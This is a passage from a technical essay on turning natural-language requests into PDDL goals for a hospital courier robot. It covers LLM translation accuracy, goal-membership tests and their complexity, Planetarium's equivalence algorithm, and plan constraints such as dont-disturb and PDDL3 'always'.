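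Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) found different figures in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They ran newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems at a time, again asking for the whole problem file, and allowed up to two rounds of repair after the first attempt. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right, or 98.3% if the prompt included one worked example. Claude Opus 4.7 got all 60 right with and without the example. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, got 26.7% without an example and 41.7% with one. Repair explains little of the difference, since GPT-5.5 reached 93.2% on its first attempt without an example.

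These results show that the 2024 figures no longer describe the best models, but they are weaker evidence that translation is solved. Planetarium has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen its problems in training, a risk that Dantas and colleagues raise for the whole field. Sixty correct answers out of 60 are also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that much of their text is already close to the structure of PDDL, unlike what a hurried nurse would type.

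They also tried tasks with numbers and durations, where 98.3% of GPT-5.5's files passed every automatic check but only 6.7% matched the reference file. The comparison was strict enough that a correct file could fail it, so the true accuracy lies somewhere between these two figures.

One of their automatic checks was a second call to a language model, the critic, which compared the PDDL with the description and accepted or rejected it. They reviewed 24 of the critic's decisions by hand and agreed with 13. It rejected 8 of the 17 files they considered faithful to the description and accepted 3 of the 7 they considered unfaithful. The critic was GPT-4.1 mini, and a stronger model may well do better. But a poor critic can introduce errors as well as miss them. In one set of problems, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% after the repairs, so some repairs had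 changed files that were already correct.

### An error budget for 10,000 requests

Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 requests a year and should refuse 500 of them. If the translator fails to decline these at the rates Balyo and colleagues measured for inexpressible requests, about 22 would get through with the best model (500 × 2/45) and about 44 with the worst (500 × 4/45). These figures illustrate the scale of the problem but are not predictions, because the rates come from a different kind of refusal.

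The sample is also small. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. For 2 errors in 45, the exact interval is 0.5% to 15.2%, and for 4 errors in 45 it is 2.5% to 21.2%.

| | 2 errors in 45 | 4 errors in 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to get through, out of 500 | 22 | 44 |
| 95% interval | 3 to 76 | 12 to 106 |
| Expected if each person tries three times | 64 | 122 |

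The intervals overlap too much to establish which of the six models is safest. Even a model that made no errors on the 45 requests would not be proven safe. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such requests get through, the hospital would have to test 299 of them without a failure. The intervals are also valid only if the 45 requests are a fair sample of what people will ask, and requests about tanks and shotguns are not a fair sample for a hospital.

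The last row of the table applies if people reword a refused request and try again. It treats the three attempts as independent, which is probably too pessimistic, because a model that declines a request once tends to decline a similar one. But repetition still helps the requester somewhat. Balyo and colleagues note that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

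The membership test comes next, and how many of the 22 or 44 it rejects depends on the translation method. With free generation, it rejects every goal outside the permitted set, but it has nothing to reject if a grammar or a set of templates already restricts the output to permitted goals.

The other 9,500 requests, which are legitimate, probably produce more wrong goals than these 500 do. Across all six models, 270 answers to legitimate requests included five wrong goals and nine mistaken refusals. At those rates, about 176 of the 9,500 requests would lead to a goal that nobody asked for, and another 317 would be refused by mistake. These rates are rough too, because the six models answered the same 45 requests. But legitimate requests are 19 times as common as the ones the hospital should refuse, so even a low error rate among them produces many errors. The people who make legitimate requests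 are also in the best position to notice an error, if the system shows them what it is about to do.

### Showing the goal or the plan to the person who asked

The simplest way to confirm a formal goal is to show the user a paraphrase of it. For `(at sample lab)` the system might display "When the robot finishes, the sample will be in the lab", and the nurse who had written "don't" would see the mistake. A fixed template should produce this sentence from the formal goal alone. If a language model writes it and is also given the original request, the sentence may match the request instead of the goal, which hides the error.

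A paraphrase is a good way to catch a wrong item, a wrong place or a lost negation, but it can't reveal what the goal leaves out. The sentence above accurately describes `(at sample lab)` without mentioning that the medicine may end up anywhere. People who confirm dozens of requests a day may also stop reading the paraphrases.

There is little evidence on how well this works in practice. Rosa and colleagues mention explaining the PDDL back to the user only as future work. Dantas and colleagues discuss NL2Spec, which asks the user about ambiguous requirements before writing a temporal logic formula. They report that errors of meaning persist for new or ambiguous requirements even with such a dialogue.

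A sample plan shows more. If the system lists the three actions that take the medicine from the pharmacy to the lab, a nurse who asked about a blood sample can object without knowing any PDDL. A plan also shows side effects that the goal doesn't mention. In the six-action plan for `(at sample lab)`, the robot first takes the medicine to the ward. In PDDL-ART, the model compares the plan with the task description instead of a person doing so. Kamale and Berenson call this check a proxy, because it is hard to formally verify without an expert that the files and the demonstration encode the same task.

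But her approval covers only the plan she saw. The shortest plan for `(at sample lab)` leaves the medicine in the pharmacy, so she has no reason to object. If the robot later has to replan because a corridor is blocked, it may choose a route she would have rejected.

Neither kind of confirmation replaces the membership test. A person who wants the medicine in the lab, even though the hospital's rules forbid it, will confirm `(at medicine lab)` because it correctly translates their request.

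### Goals that people leave unsaid

A goal can match a request accurately and still not be what the person wanted, because people leave out what they take for granted. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the current account. This achieves the stated goal of paying the rent but triggers overdraft fees.

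They adopt a definition from Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024). Let *G* be the atoms in the stated goal, *W* all the atoms that the person wants, and *s*(π) the state in which plan π ends when the robot carries it out. The goal is misaligned if there is some plan π for which

*G* ⊆ *s*(π) and *W* ⊈ *s*(π)

A stated goal is misaligned if the robot could achieve it and still leave the person without something they wanted. If the nurse wants the sample in the lab and the medicine still in the pharmacy, but asks only for the first, the six-action plan shows that her stated goal is misaligned, even if the robot never chooses that plan.

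According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, such gaps arise because the user is mistaken about what the robot knows and can do. Their method uses the robot's own model to find a plan that includes as few questions as possible to the user about goals that are probably missing. The user's expectations narrow the search. Sikes and Sreedharan assume that everything the user wants is true in the final state the user expects, so the atoms in that state are the only candidate goals.

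For the courier, this leaves at most three questions. The nurse expects the four-action plan, which ends with the robot and the sample in the lab, the medicine in the pharmacy and the hand empty, and she has already stated one of these four atoms. If she confirms that the medicine has to be in the pharmacy, the system can skip the question about the hand, because a robot that has set down both items is holding nothing. Unlike a paraphrase, these questions cover conditions that the goal omits.

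They still miss anything the domain model can't represent, such as medicine that spoils in a warm ward. They also cover only the final state, so the ten-action detour that takes the medicine away and brings it back satisfies both of the nurse's wishes. And the method depends on knowing what she expects, which is rarely clear from a short message.

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can find the missing goals. They generated 500 problems in five standard planning domains, gave the simulated person some false beliefs about the initial state, and deleted between one and five atoms from the goal the robot received. The models saw both versions of the problem and the plan the person expected, and had to name everything the person wanted. None of them asked a question unprompted. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, recovered the complete goal in 52% of the planetary rover problems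 and 12% of the satellite problems.

In a second experiment, the models were prompted to ask questions, and another language model that knew the true goal answered them. This helped in some domains. With one pair of prompts, Gemma-4-26B's share of complete goals rose from 11% to 47% in a block-stacking domain. But Qwen's result for the rovers fell from 52% to 37%. One likely cause is that the models started to invent goals. The share of answers with at least one invented atom rose from 11% to 36% on average for Qwen and from 17% to 33% for Gemma.

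These numbers may not reflect performance with real people, because the simulated user sometimes listed every goal outright, which made the task easier, and sometimes gave false information. The models were also fairly small ones that researchers can run themselves, so the leading commercial models might do better.

Invented atoms are a particular problem for a system with a permitted set. Suppose the nurse asks for the sample to go to the lab, and after a few questions the model adds an atom for delivering the medicine to the ward. The combined goal is the fourth entry on the hospital's list, so it passes the membership test, and the robot makes a delivery that no one requested. A safer design lets the model propose missing atoms but adds each one only after the person confirms it.

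Even a correct addition can cause a goal to be rejected. If the nurse confirms that the medicine must stay in the pharmacy, her goal becomes `(and (at sample lab) (at medicine pharmacy))`. An exact-match test will reject this goal because it isn't one of the hospital's four entries, although all three states that satisfy it also satisfy `(at sample lab)`, which the hospital permits.

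## Testing whether a goal is in the set

A membership test can compare the states that satisfy each goal as well as the goals' wording. This takes more computation than an exact-match test, which compares only wording, but it can identify a permitted goal in unfamiliar wording. Let R be the set of reachable states (45 for the courier), and let R_g be the set of reachable states that satisfy a goal *g*.

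### Matching the text

The fastest test accepts a goal if it matches an entry character for character. A program can do this with one lookup in a hash table, however long the list is. The test never accepts a goal that the owners didn't write down, provided that the names in it still refer to the same things. But it refuses a goal that has an extra space, and it refuses `(and (at sample lab) (at medicine ward))` because the hospital's entry puts the medicine first. Five atoms can appear in 120 orders, and a language model that translates requests may produce any of them.

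Normalising both goals before comparing them removes these differences. The program parses each goal, drops comments and spacing, deletes repeated atoms and sorts the rest. This is still fast, since sorting *n* atoms takes roughly *n* log *n* steps. If the goals only join atoms with "and", normalising finds every match that logic alone can find. This is because if *g* contains an atom that *h* lacks, the set of exactly the atoms in *h* satisfies *h* but not *g*, so the goals differ.

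Even after normalising, the test rejects goals that have the same meaning as a permitted goal only because of how the domain works. Rosa and colleagues compared generated problem files with reference files atom by atom, ignoring order, and also by meaning. In one run of 60 Planetarium problems, repair raised the number of files with the right meaning from 11 to 16, but the number that matched atom by atom rose only from 11 to 12, so the atom-by-atom comparison missed 4 of the 16 correct files. In the three other runs that used both comparisons, the two gave the same final totals. The files also contained initial states, so these figures give only a rough idea of how often normalising would fail on goals alone.

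### Logical equivalence

Two goals are logically equivalent if the same sets of atoms satisfy both. Testing for equivalence matters when goals contain "or" or "not". For example, `(or (at sample lab) (and (at sample lab) (hand-empty)))` is equivalent to `(at sample lab)`, because the sample has to be in the lab either way and the hand doesn't have to be empty. Sorting the atoms doesn't show that these goals are equivalent, but a test of logical equivalence does, so it accepts the longer goal if `(at sample lab)` is in the permitted set.

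The test still rejects the permitted double delivery if someone adds `(hand-empty)` to it. Of the 4,096 sets of the courier's atoms, 1,024 contain both deliveries, and 512 of those lack `(hand-empty)`. The robot can't reach any of these 512 sets, but a purely logical test can't rule them out because it doesn't use the domain model.

Deciding logical equivalence is coNP-complete. This means that a "no" always has a short proof, here a single set of atoms that satisfies one goal and not the other, but a "yes" may not have one. A computer can try all 4,096 sets in almost no time, but with 60 atoms there are about 10¹⁸ sets, and a program that checked a billion per second would need 37 years. Modern logic solvers are usually much faster, but nobody can guarantee this for every goal.

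*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) compares ways of storing logical formulas by which questions a program can answer about them quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the formula's length. No quick test of equivalence exists for general formulas unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. There is a quick test for ordered binary decision diagrams, which are branching charts that check one atom at a time in a fixed order and end in true or false. The hospital could convert its permitted goals into these diagrams in advance, but the program would also have to convert each incoming goal, and some formulas become enormously longer in this form.

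### Equivalence over reachable states

A test can take the domain into account by checking whether R_g = R_h. It then accepts the double delivery with `(hand-empty)`, because the same three states satisfy both versions. This is the right standard for a membership test because every plan ends in a reachable state, so two goals that pass have exactly the same plans. The planner may still return a different one of those plans when the wording changes, because many search methods use the goal's atoms for guidance.

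The difficulty is knowing which states are reachable. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists in STRIPS, the basic form of planning that the courier uses, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE are harder than those in coNP, although nobody has proved it.

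Bylander showed that a program can solve planning problems with modest memory by repeatedly halving the plan. To find out whether a plan of at most N actions leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible state as a midpoint. It checks whether one plan of half the length reaches the midpoint and another leads from there to the target state, dividing each half in the same way. With 60 atoms, a shortest plan could in principle have about 10¹⁸ actions, but the program needs to remember only about 60 midpoints at a time. It may still take exponentially long. Bylander completed the proof by showing that planning actions can imitate each step of any computer with limited memory, so planning is at least as hard as any other problem in PSPACE.

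The equivalence test is also hard in this way. If *h* is a goal that no state satisfies, then R_g = R_h exactly when *g* is unreachable, so a program that could always decide equivalence quickly could also quickly decide whether a plan exists. Bylander's result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of one precondition and one effect, which is known to be NP-hard but may be harder than NP.

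These are worst cases, and testing is easy in a small domain. The hospital can number the courier's 45 states, store each goal as 45 bits, one per state, and test equivalence by comparing two short numbers. With ten items instead of two, the courier has 767,637 reachable states, which is still manageable, but with ten items and twenty places it has about 307 trillion, which makes storing a bit for each state impractical.

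A program can often avoid the table by finding rules that hold in every reachable state. In the courier's domain, at any time, exactly one of `(hand-empty)`, `(holding medicine)` and `(holding sample)` is true, because every action that makes one of them false makes another true. Similarly, the robot is always in exactly one of its three locations, and each item is always in exactly one of its three places or in the robot's hand. These rules allow 45 sets of atoms (3 robot locations × 15 arrangements of the items), which are exactly the reachable states, so the program doesn't need to search in this domain.

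Planning researchers use a closely related idea, the mutex group, a set of facts of which at most one can be true in any reachable state. According to *Fact-Alternating Mutex Groups for Classical Planning*, finding such groups is as hard as planning, but finding a more restricted kind is only NP-complete. In most domains, rules like these don't exclude every unreachable state. A test based on them can therefore wrongly reject a goal because of a state that can never occur, but it can't wrongly accept a goal if the rules are correct.

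### Goals that ask for more, or for less

A more lenient test also accepts goals that are stronger or weaker than an entry. A goal *g* is stronger than a permitted goal *p* if R_g ⊆ R_p, meaning that every state that satisfies *g* also satisfies *p*. It is weaker if R_p ⊆ R_g. Accepting stronger goals is tempting because the nurse's `(and (at sample lab) (at medicine pharmacy))` is one of them. A programmer can also easily accept them by accident, by checking only that all the atoms of an entry appear in the request.

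The goal `(and (at sample lab) (at medicine lab))` is also stronger than `(at sample lab)`. It holds in 3 of the 12 states that satisfy `(at sample lab)`, so the test accepts it, although nobody permitted moving the medicine to the lab. The test accepts 64 of the courier's 124 distinct goals, and 9 of those 64 require the medicine to be in the lab.

If the test also accepts the stronger goal, anyone can order the medicine moved to the lab along with the sample. There is a reasonable argument for accepting such goals, since every plan for the stronger goal is also a plan for `(at sample lab)` and the planner was already free to return it. But a planner that looks for short plans would deliver the sample in four actions and leave the medicine alone, because putting both items in the lab takes seven. With only the permitted goal, the medicine would reach the lab as a side effect of a wasteful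 plan, if at all.

Weaker goals cause the opposite problem. The goal `(or (at sample lab) (at sample pharmacy))` holds in 24 states, including all 12 that satisfy the permitted `(at sample lab)`. A test that accepts weaker goals would accept this one, and the planner may then take the sample to the pharmacy. Both deliveries take four actions, so a preference for short plans does not favour the lab. There are 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) sets of reachable states that contain those 12 states, and the test would accept a goal describing any of these sets.

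The table shows which tests accept seven goals, given the hospital's four entries. Exact text matching refuses all seven.

| Goal | Reachable states | Normalised match | Logical equivalence | Equivalence over R | Stronger allowed | Weaker allowed | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double delivery, atoms in the other order | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample in lab, or sample in lab with hand empty | 12 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
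| Double delivery with hand empty | 3 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample and medicine in lab | 3 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Sample in lab or pharmacy | 24 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| No atoms | 45 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Sample in lab and in the robot's hand | 0 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The last two rows show problems with extreme cases. A goal with no atoms is weaker than every entry, and an impossible goal is stronger than every entry because no state satisfies it and the empty set is contained in every set. Equivalence over reachable states has a similar problem. If a ward closes and one of the permitted goals becomes unreachable, every other unreachable goal becomes equivalent to it.

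Containment is the correct test if the owners have defined the permitted set by a condition. Suppose every goal must guarantee that the medicine isn't in the lab. A goal then belongs to the set exactly when all the states that satisfy it also meet the condition. Here, the condition means that the medicine is in the pharmacy, in the ward or in the robot's hand, so a goal made of atoms joined by "and" passes if it includes one of those three atoms. If there are several such conditions, the goal has to include an atom from each. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* shows that this kind of check is quick, even though comparing two general formulas is not. Checking containment between two binary decision diagrams is also quick, but only if both test the atoms in the same order. Checking equivalence doesn't have this restriction.

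If the permitted set is a list of goals, its owners can allow specific additions to an entry instead of allowing all stronger goals. The hospital could mark `(at medicine pharmacy)` as an optional atom for the entry `(at sample lab)`. The nurse's more careful goal then passes, but the one that also puts the medicine in the lab does not. An entry with *k* optional atoms permits up to 2ᵏ goals, so each entry should have only a few.

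### Goals about the whole plan

Owners can write maintenance goals, such as keeping the medicine in the pharmacy, and other goals about the whole plan in LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces), which has words like "always" and "eventually". A trace is the sequence of states that a plan passes through. It is easy to miss that two different LTLf formulas mean the same thing. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the example of "always eventually *p*" and "eventually always *p*", which both mean only that *p* is true in the last state. For the courier, "always eventually the sample is in the lab" therefore means the same as the ordinary goal `(at sample lab)`, but a membership test that compares wording would refuse it.

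De Giacomo and Vardi explain that deciding whether an LTLf formula can be true, or whether one formula implies another, is PSPACE-complete. Two formulas are equivalent if each implies the other, so testing equivalence is just as hard. They show why by translating a planning task, including its actions, initial state and goal, into one formula that can be true exactly when a plan exists. Smith and Vardi (2021), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, note that these problems are in the same complexity class for LDLf, a more expressive logic that adds regular expressions.

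Bauer and Haslum (2010), in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, point out that a program can check before planning whether such a goal is possible in principle, and that the computation needed depends only on the length of the goal formula. They give a pair of PDDL constraints that no finite plan can satisfy together. For the courier, the pair would be that whenever the sample is in the lab, it must later be somewhere else, and whenever it is somewhere else, it must later be in the lab. A robot could satisfy both by carrying the sample back and forth forever, but any plan that ends breaks one of them.

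The program can sometimes take a shortcut when a rule applies to every object of a type. Suppose a rule covers every pairing of a hospital's 5 drugs and 12 wards. If the rule has a suitable form and the two types have no objects in common, the program can check one drug with one ward instead of all 60 pairs.

The owners and the planner also have to interpret the formulas in the same way. If the plan is empty and the sample is already in the lab, "In the next state, the sample is in the lab" is false in LTLf, because there is no next state. But many planners treat the last state as repeating forever, which makes the statement true. Bauer and Haslum proved that the two readings agree on every formula without "next", so the hospital can avoid the problem by leaving "next" out of its permitted goals. They also proved that any two formulas equivalent in ordinary temporal logic, which assumes infinite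 traces, remain equivalent if the last state repeats. A program that treats the last state as repeating can therefore normalise goals with the standard rewriting rules.

### How Planetarium compares two planning problems

Zuo and colleagues needed a test of meaning to grade the translations in Planetarium, since there are many correct ways to write the same problem. Their definition treats two problems as equivalent if some one-to-one renaming *f* of the atoms turns one into the other. The renaming has to match up the states and actions of the two problems as well as their initial states and goal states. For the goals, this means

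S_g₂ = { {*f*(*p*) : *p* ∈ *s*} : *s* ∈ S_g₁ }

Both problems use the same domain file, so only the objects can change names. The algorithm has four steps.

1. It draws two scene graphs for each problem, one for the initial state and one for the goal. Every object gets a node, and so does every atom. Lines connect each atom to its objects, with labels for the predicate, the object's position in the atom, and whether the atom belongs to the initial state or the goal.
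2. It checks for easy answers. If the problems have different numbers of objects, or if their initial graphs don't match, they are not equivalent. If the complete graphs match as written, they are equivalent.
3. Otherwise, it completes both goals by adding every atom that is true in all the reachable states that satisfy the goal.
4. It joins each initial graph to its completed goal graph and tests whether the two results are isomorphic, which means that some pairing of their nodes preserves all the lines and labels.

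In the courier example, the graph of the permitted double delivery has five object nodes and two atom nodes. The version with `(hand-empty)` has three atom nodes, so the graphs don't match as written. Completion adds `(hand-empty)` to the permitted goal. Both goals then contain the same three atoms, and their graphs match.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns "true" if and only if the two problems are equivalent under their definition. A matching of the graphs pairs up the objects, which gives the renaming that the definition requires, and any such renaming gives a matching. The algorithm took an average of 12 milliseconds per problem on a laptop.

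The speed depends on the completion step, which Zuo and colleagues showed how to do efficiently for only three domains. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, one rule is that if the goal specifies a room for every ball, any gripper it doesn't mention must be free. The same reasoning shows that the courier's hand must be empty. In Blocks World, if the goal specifies what is on top of every block, any block without something specified beneath it must be on the table. They simplified the third domain, Floor Tile, in which robots paint tiles, by removing a predicate that stopped robots from passing certain tiles.

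Anyone who wants to use the algorithm in a new domain has to write rules like these. If they miss one, equivalent goals can look different, and a membership test then rejects a permitted goal. Adding a wrong rule is worse, because different goals can then look the same. In 2026, Rosa and colleagues could still use the algorithm only for these three domains and compared goals atom by atom in the others.

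Completion also works only for goals that join atoms with "and", as all of Planetarium's goals do. No atom is true in all 24 states where the sample is in the lab or the pharmacy, so completing that goal adds nothing. Completing "sample in the ward or the pharmacy" also adds nothing, so the two goals would look identical after completion.

### "A sample" and "this sample"

Planetarium's algorithm has a second mode for descriptions such as "make a tower of height 3", where any blocks can be used. In this mode, it compares the initial graphs with each other and the goal graphs with each other, without joining the initial graphs to the goal graphs, so an object in the goal doesn't have to match a particular object in the initial state.

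Suppose the hospital has two blood samples, A in the ward and B in the pharmacy, and permits only A to go to the lab. If someone requests that B go to the lab, the standard mode rejects the goal because A starts in the ward and B doesn't. The mode for unspecified objects accepts it because both goals put one item in one place. For the same reason, it would treat all six single deliveries in the courier's original domain, including `(at medicine lab)`, as the same goal.

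The standard mode isn't safe for a membership test either. If both samples start in the ward, nothing in the graphs distinguishes A from B, so the mode accepts a goal naming either one. If the courier's medicine and sample both start in the pharmacy, swapping their names leaves the initial state unchanged, so the algorithm treats `(at medicine lab)` as equivalent to `(at sample lab)`. This is fine in a benchmark, where a translator can name blocks arbitrarily, but not in a hospital, where the names refer to real things.

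A membership test should therefore not allow renaming. The comparison by Rosa and colleagues first checks whether the files match with their existing names and tries other pairings only if that fails. A membership test can stop after the first check. It then needs no graphs, only a comparison of the two completed sets of atoms. Names must also be unique over time. If the hospital calls every blood sample `sample`, a permission granted for Monday's sample also applies to Tuesday's, and comparing goals cannot detect this.

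A request for "a sample" leaves the choice to the planner. In PDDL, the goal would be `(exists (?s - specimen) (at ?s lab))`, which is satisfied when any sample is at the lab. If the hospital permits only sample A, this goal is weaker than the permitted one, and the planner may deliver B because B is closer. If the hospital permits every sample, any choice is acceptable, but an exact test still rejects the goal unless the owners add an entry for it. It is simpler for the system to choose a particular sample before the test and show that choice to the person who asked.

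### A procedure that refuses when it cannot decide

The following procedure tests equivalence over reachable states, with names fixed and optional atoms allowed. It handles only goals that join atoms with "and", as all four of the hospital's entries do.

The check takes the goal text, the entries of the permitted set, the planning model, a state and a limit. It parses the text, then applies three tests in order. It refuses the goal with "unsupported form" if the goal contains anything but atoms joined by "and", with "unknown name" if the goal uses a name that the model lacks, and with "empty goal" if the goal has no atoms.

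  search for a reachable state that satisfies g
  if the search runs out of time:              REFUSE "undecided"
  if there is no such state:                   REFUSE "unreachable"

  undecided = false
  for each entry e:
    h = e.core ∪ (g ∩ e.optional)
    if h = g or complete(h) = complete(g):
      if g ⊆ state:   REPORT "already true" and stop without planning
      else:           ACCEPT g under entry e
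    if completing h or g ran out of time:
      undecided = true

  if undecided:                                REFUSE "undecided"
  else:                                        REFUSE "not permitted"
```

The function `complete` adds the atoms that are true in every reachable state satisfying the goal. It starts from one such state and treats each extra atom in that state as a candidate. For each candidate, it searches for another reachable state that satisfies the goal without that atom. It drops the candidate if such a state exists and keeps it otherwise. For the double delivery, the first state might have the robot in the lab with an empty hand. A second state with the robot in the pharmacy rules out `(robot-at lab)`, but no state rules out `(hand-empty)`, so the completed goal has three atoms. An entry that has become unreachable has no completion and matches nothing.

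With `(at medicine pharmacy)` as an optional atom for the sample delivery, the procedure accepts the nurse's careful goal. It rejects a goal with both the sample and the medicine in the lab as not permitted, and a goal with the sample in both the lab and the robot's hand as unreachable. It rejects "sample in the lab or the pharmacy" because of its form. The rule about form also rejects some permitted goals, such as `(at sample lab)` written in a longer way with an "or", but a translator can usually avoid this by writing simpler goals.

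A goal that is already true still has to be in the permitted set. At the start, `(at medicine pharmacy)` is true, but it isn't a permitted goal on its own, so the system refuses it. `(robot-at pharmacy)` is also true at the start, and it is permitted, so the system tells the person that the goal is already met and closes the request. If the system kept the goal active, the robot might drive back to the pharmacy hours later, after someone else had sent it to the ward.

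The time limit matters because some of these searches are PSPACE-hard, and no program is guaranteed to finish them quickly. If the system accepted goals whenever time ran out, anyone could get a forbidden goal through by making it complicated enough. Refusing goals that time out means that complicated but legitimate ones sometimes fail, so the log should record "undecided" separately from "not permitted". The owners can then see whether they need to allow more time or add an entry. A goal that matches an entry atom for atom doesn't need completing, so the only search that can delay it is the search for a state that satisfies it, which the planner would have to do anyway.

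## Limiting how a permitted goal is reached

The goal `(at sample lab)` is on the hospital's list of permitted goals, but it describes only the state in which a plan ends. The planner can choose any sequence of actions that reaches that state. To restrict that choice, the owners need rules that apply throughout the plan.

Suppose the hospital wants to keep blood away from the area where staff prepare medicines. It adds the rule that the robot must never be in the pharmacy while holding the sample. Three of the 45 reachable states break this rule, one for each place where the medicine can be. The four-action plan avoids all three, but this five-action plan does not:

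| Action | Robot afterwards | Sample afterwards | Does the state obey the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| move from pharmacy to ward | ward | ward | yes |
| pick up sample in ward | ward | in hand | yes |
| move from ward to pharmacy | pharmacy | in hand | no |
| move from pharmacy to lab | lab | in hand | yes |
| drop sample in lab | lab | lab | yes |

Both plans end in the same state, so no test of that state can distinguish them. A planner that doesn't search for the shortest plan could return either.

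The rule also indirectly rules out the 12 states in which the sample is lying in the pharmacy, because the robot would have to hold the sample there before putting it down. That leaves 30 of the 45 states reachable. The robot can still achieve all four of the hospital's permitted goals, but not `(at sample pharmacy)`. Owners who add a rule should check whether it blocks any goal they meant to allow.

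If the door between the ward and the lab is shut, the sample can reach the lab only through the pharmacy, so no safe plan exists. The robot can still safely reach 15 states, but the sample isn't in the lab in any of them. The correct output is a refusal, which has to come from the planner because a membership test without the rule would still classify the goal as reachable.

The refusal should include the reason. To find it, the system can run the planner again without the rule. If this produces the five-action plan, the rule is the obstacle. The system must not send this plan to the robot, but a person can then open the door or carry the sample.

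### Constraints that outrank the goal

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed two kinds of constraint for classical planners, inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting people before obeying them. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

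A `dont-disturb` constraint protects a condition *C* throughout the plan. Let *s*₀ be the initial state and *s*ⱼ the state after action *j*. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every *j* and every choice θ of objects for the variables in *C*,

*s*₀ ⊨ *C*θ implies *s*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ

where ⊨ means that the condition is true in that state. For the disk, *C* could be "file *f* still exists or is on tape". The agent may then delete a file only after backing it up.

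A `restore` constraint applies only to the final state *s*ₙ, and it makes an exception for changes that the goal *G* requires:

*s*₀ ⊨ *C*θ implies (*s*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ)

Weld and Etzioni let `dont-disturb` override the goal because it covers harm that no order should justify. If the agent can free disk space only by destroying valuable files, it should refuse. They intended `restore` for tidiness, such as compressing a file again after reading it. They assume that a person would rather have a file left uncompressed than have an order not carried out.

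The hospital could use `dont-disturb` for the pharmacy rule and `restore` for `(at medicine pharmacy)`. The six-action plan that leaves the medicine in the ward would then need four more actions to bring it back, making it the ten-action detour from earlier. To prevent the detour, the hospital would also need `dont-disturb` for the medicine.

`dont-disturb` protects only what is true at the start, so it is weaker than "never". If the robot starts in the pharmacy with the sample already in its hand, the constraint protects nothing, and the robot may leave and come back with the sample any number of times. The same limit keeps any set of these constraints consistent, since a plan with no actions satisfies all of them.

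The planner looks for threats each time it considers adding an action. It compares every effect of the action with every constraint and works out the circumstances in which the effect would do harm. For the move from the ward to the pharmacy, the harmful circumstance is `(holding sample)`. If there is a threat, the planner has four possible responses:

- It can disavow the threat, and add the action, if the effect was already true in the initial state.
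- It can confront the threat if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making that condition false first. If driving spills the sample only when the lid is off, the robot puts the lid on.
- It can evade the threat by ensuring that the harmful circumstance won't hold after the action, for instance by copying a file to tape before deleting it.
- Otherwise, it refuses to add the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

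To evade, the courier would have to put the sample down before entering the pharmacy, which doesn't help deliver it by that route. The planner therefore rejects the move and tries moving directly to the lab.

However, the literal wording of disavowal would let the robot return to the pharmacy with the sample, because the robot starts there and `(robot-at pharmacy)` is true in the initial state. Returning with the sample would violate the constraint as Weld and Etzioni define it. For a rule that combines two atoms, the planner should check whether the initial state already violated the whole rule, not whether one of the atoms was true.

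Checking an effect against a constraint is quick, but constraints can speed up or slow down the search as a whole. Ruling out actions leaves fewer options to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and in some cases it may never stop.

Tidying up is less reliable. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds actions to clean up, dropping any cleanup goal it can't achieve. If it has chosen an action that makes a permanent mess, it doesn't go back to look for a cleaner alternative. Weld and Etzioni found no such failures in the cases they examined, where most actions were easy to reverse.

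### Writing the rule in PDDL3 and LTLf

PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, has state-trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. Most of them translate directly into LTLf. In the table, G means "always", F means "eventually", and *a* W *b* means that *a* stays true until *b* becomes true, or to the end of the plan if *b* never does.

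| PDDL3 | Meaning | LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| `(always a)` | *a* is true in every state | G *a* |
| `(sometime a)` | *a* is true in at least one state | F *a* |
| `(at-most-once a)` | *a* is true for at most one unbroken stretch | G(*a* → (*a* W G¬*a*)) |
| `(sometime-after a b)` | whenever *a* is true, *b* is true then or later | G(*a* → F *b*) |
| `(sometime-before a b)` | *b* is true at some point before *a* is first true | ¬*a* W (*b* ∧ ¬*a*) |

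The robot's rule needs only `always`:

```
(:constraints
  (always (not (and (robot-at pharmacy)
                    (holding sample)))))
```

In LTLf, the rule that the robot must never be at the pharmacy while holding the sample is G¬(robot-at pharmacy ∧ holding sample). Unlike the safety constraints in the 1998 version of PDDL, this formula rules out plans that break the rule partway through. Unlike `dont-disturb`, it also applies to the initial state, so no plan is acceptable if the robot starts in the pharmacy holding the sample.

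### Building the rule into the planning task

Many planners accept only goals about the final state. To use one of them, a program can first turn the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the states of a plan one by one and remembers what matters for the rule. For the pharmacy rule, the automaton has two states:

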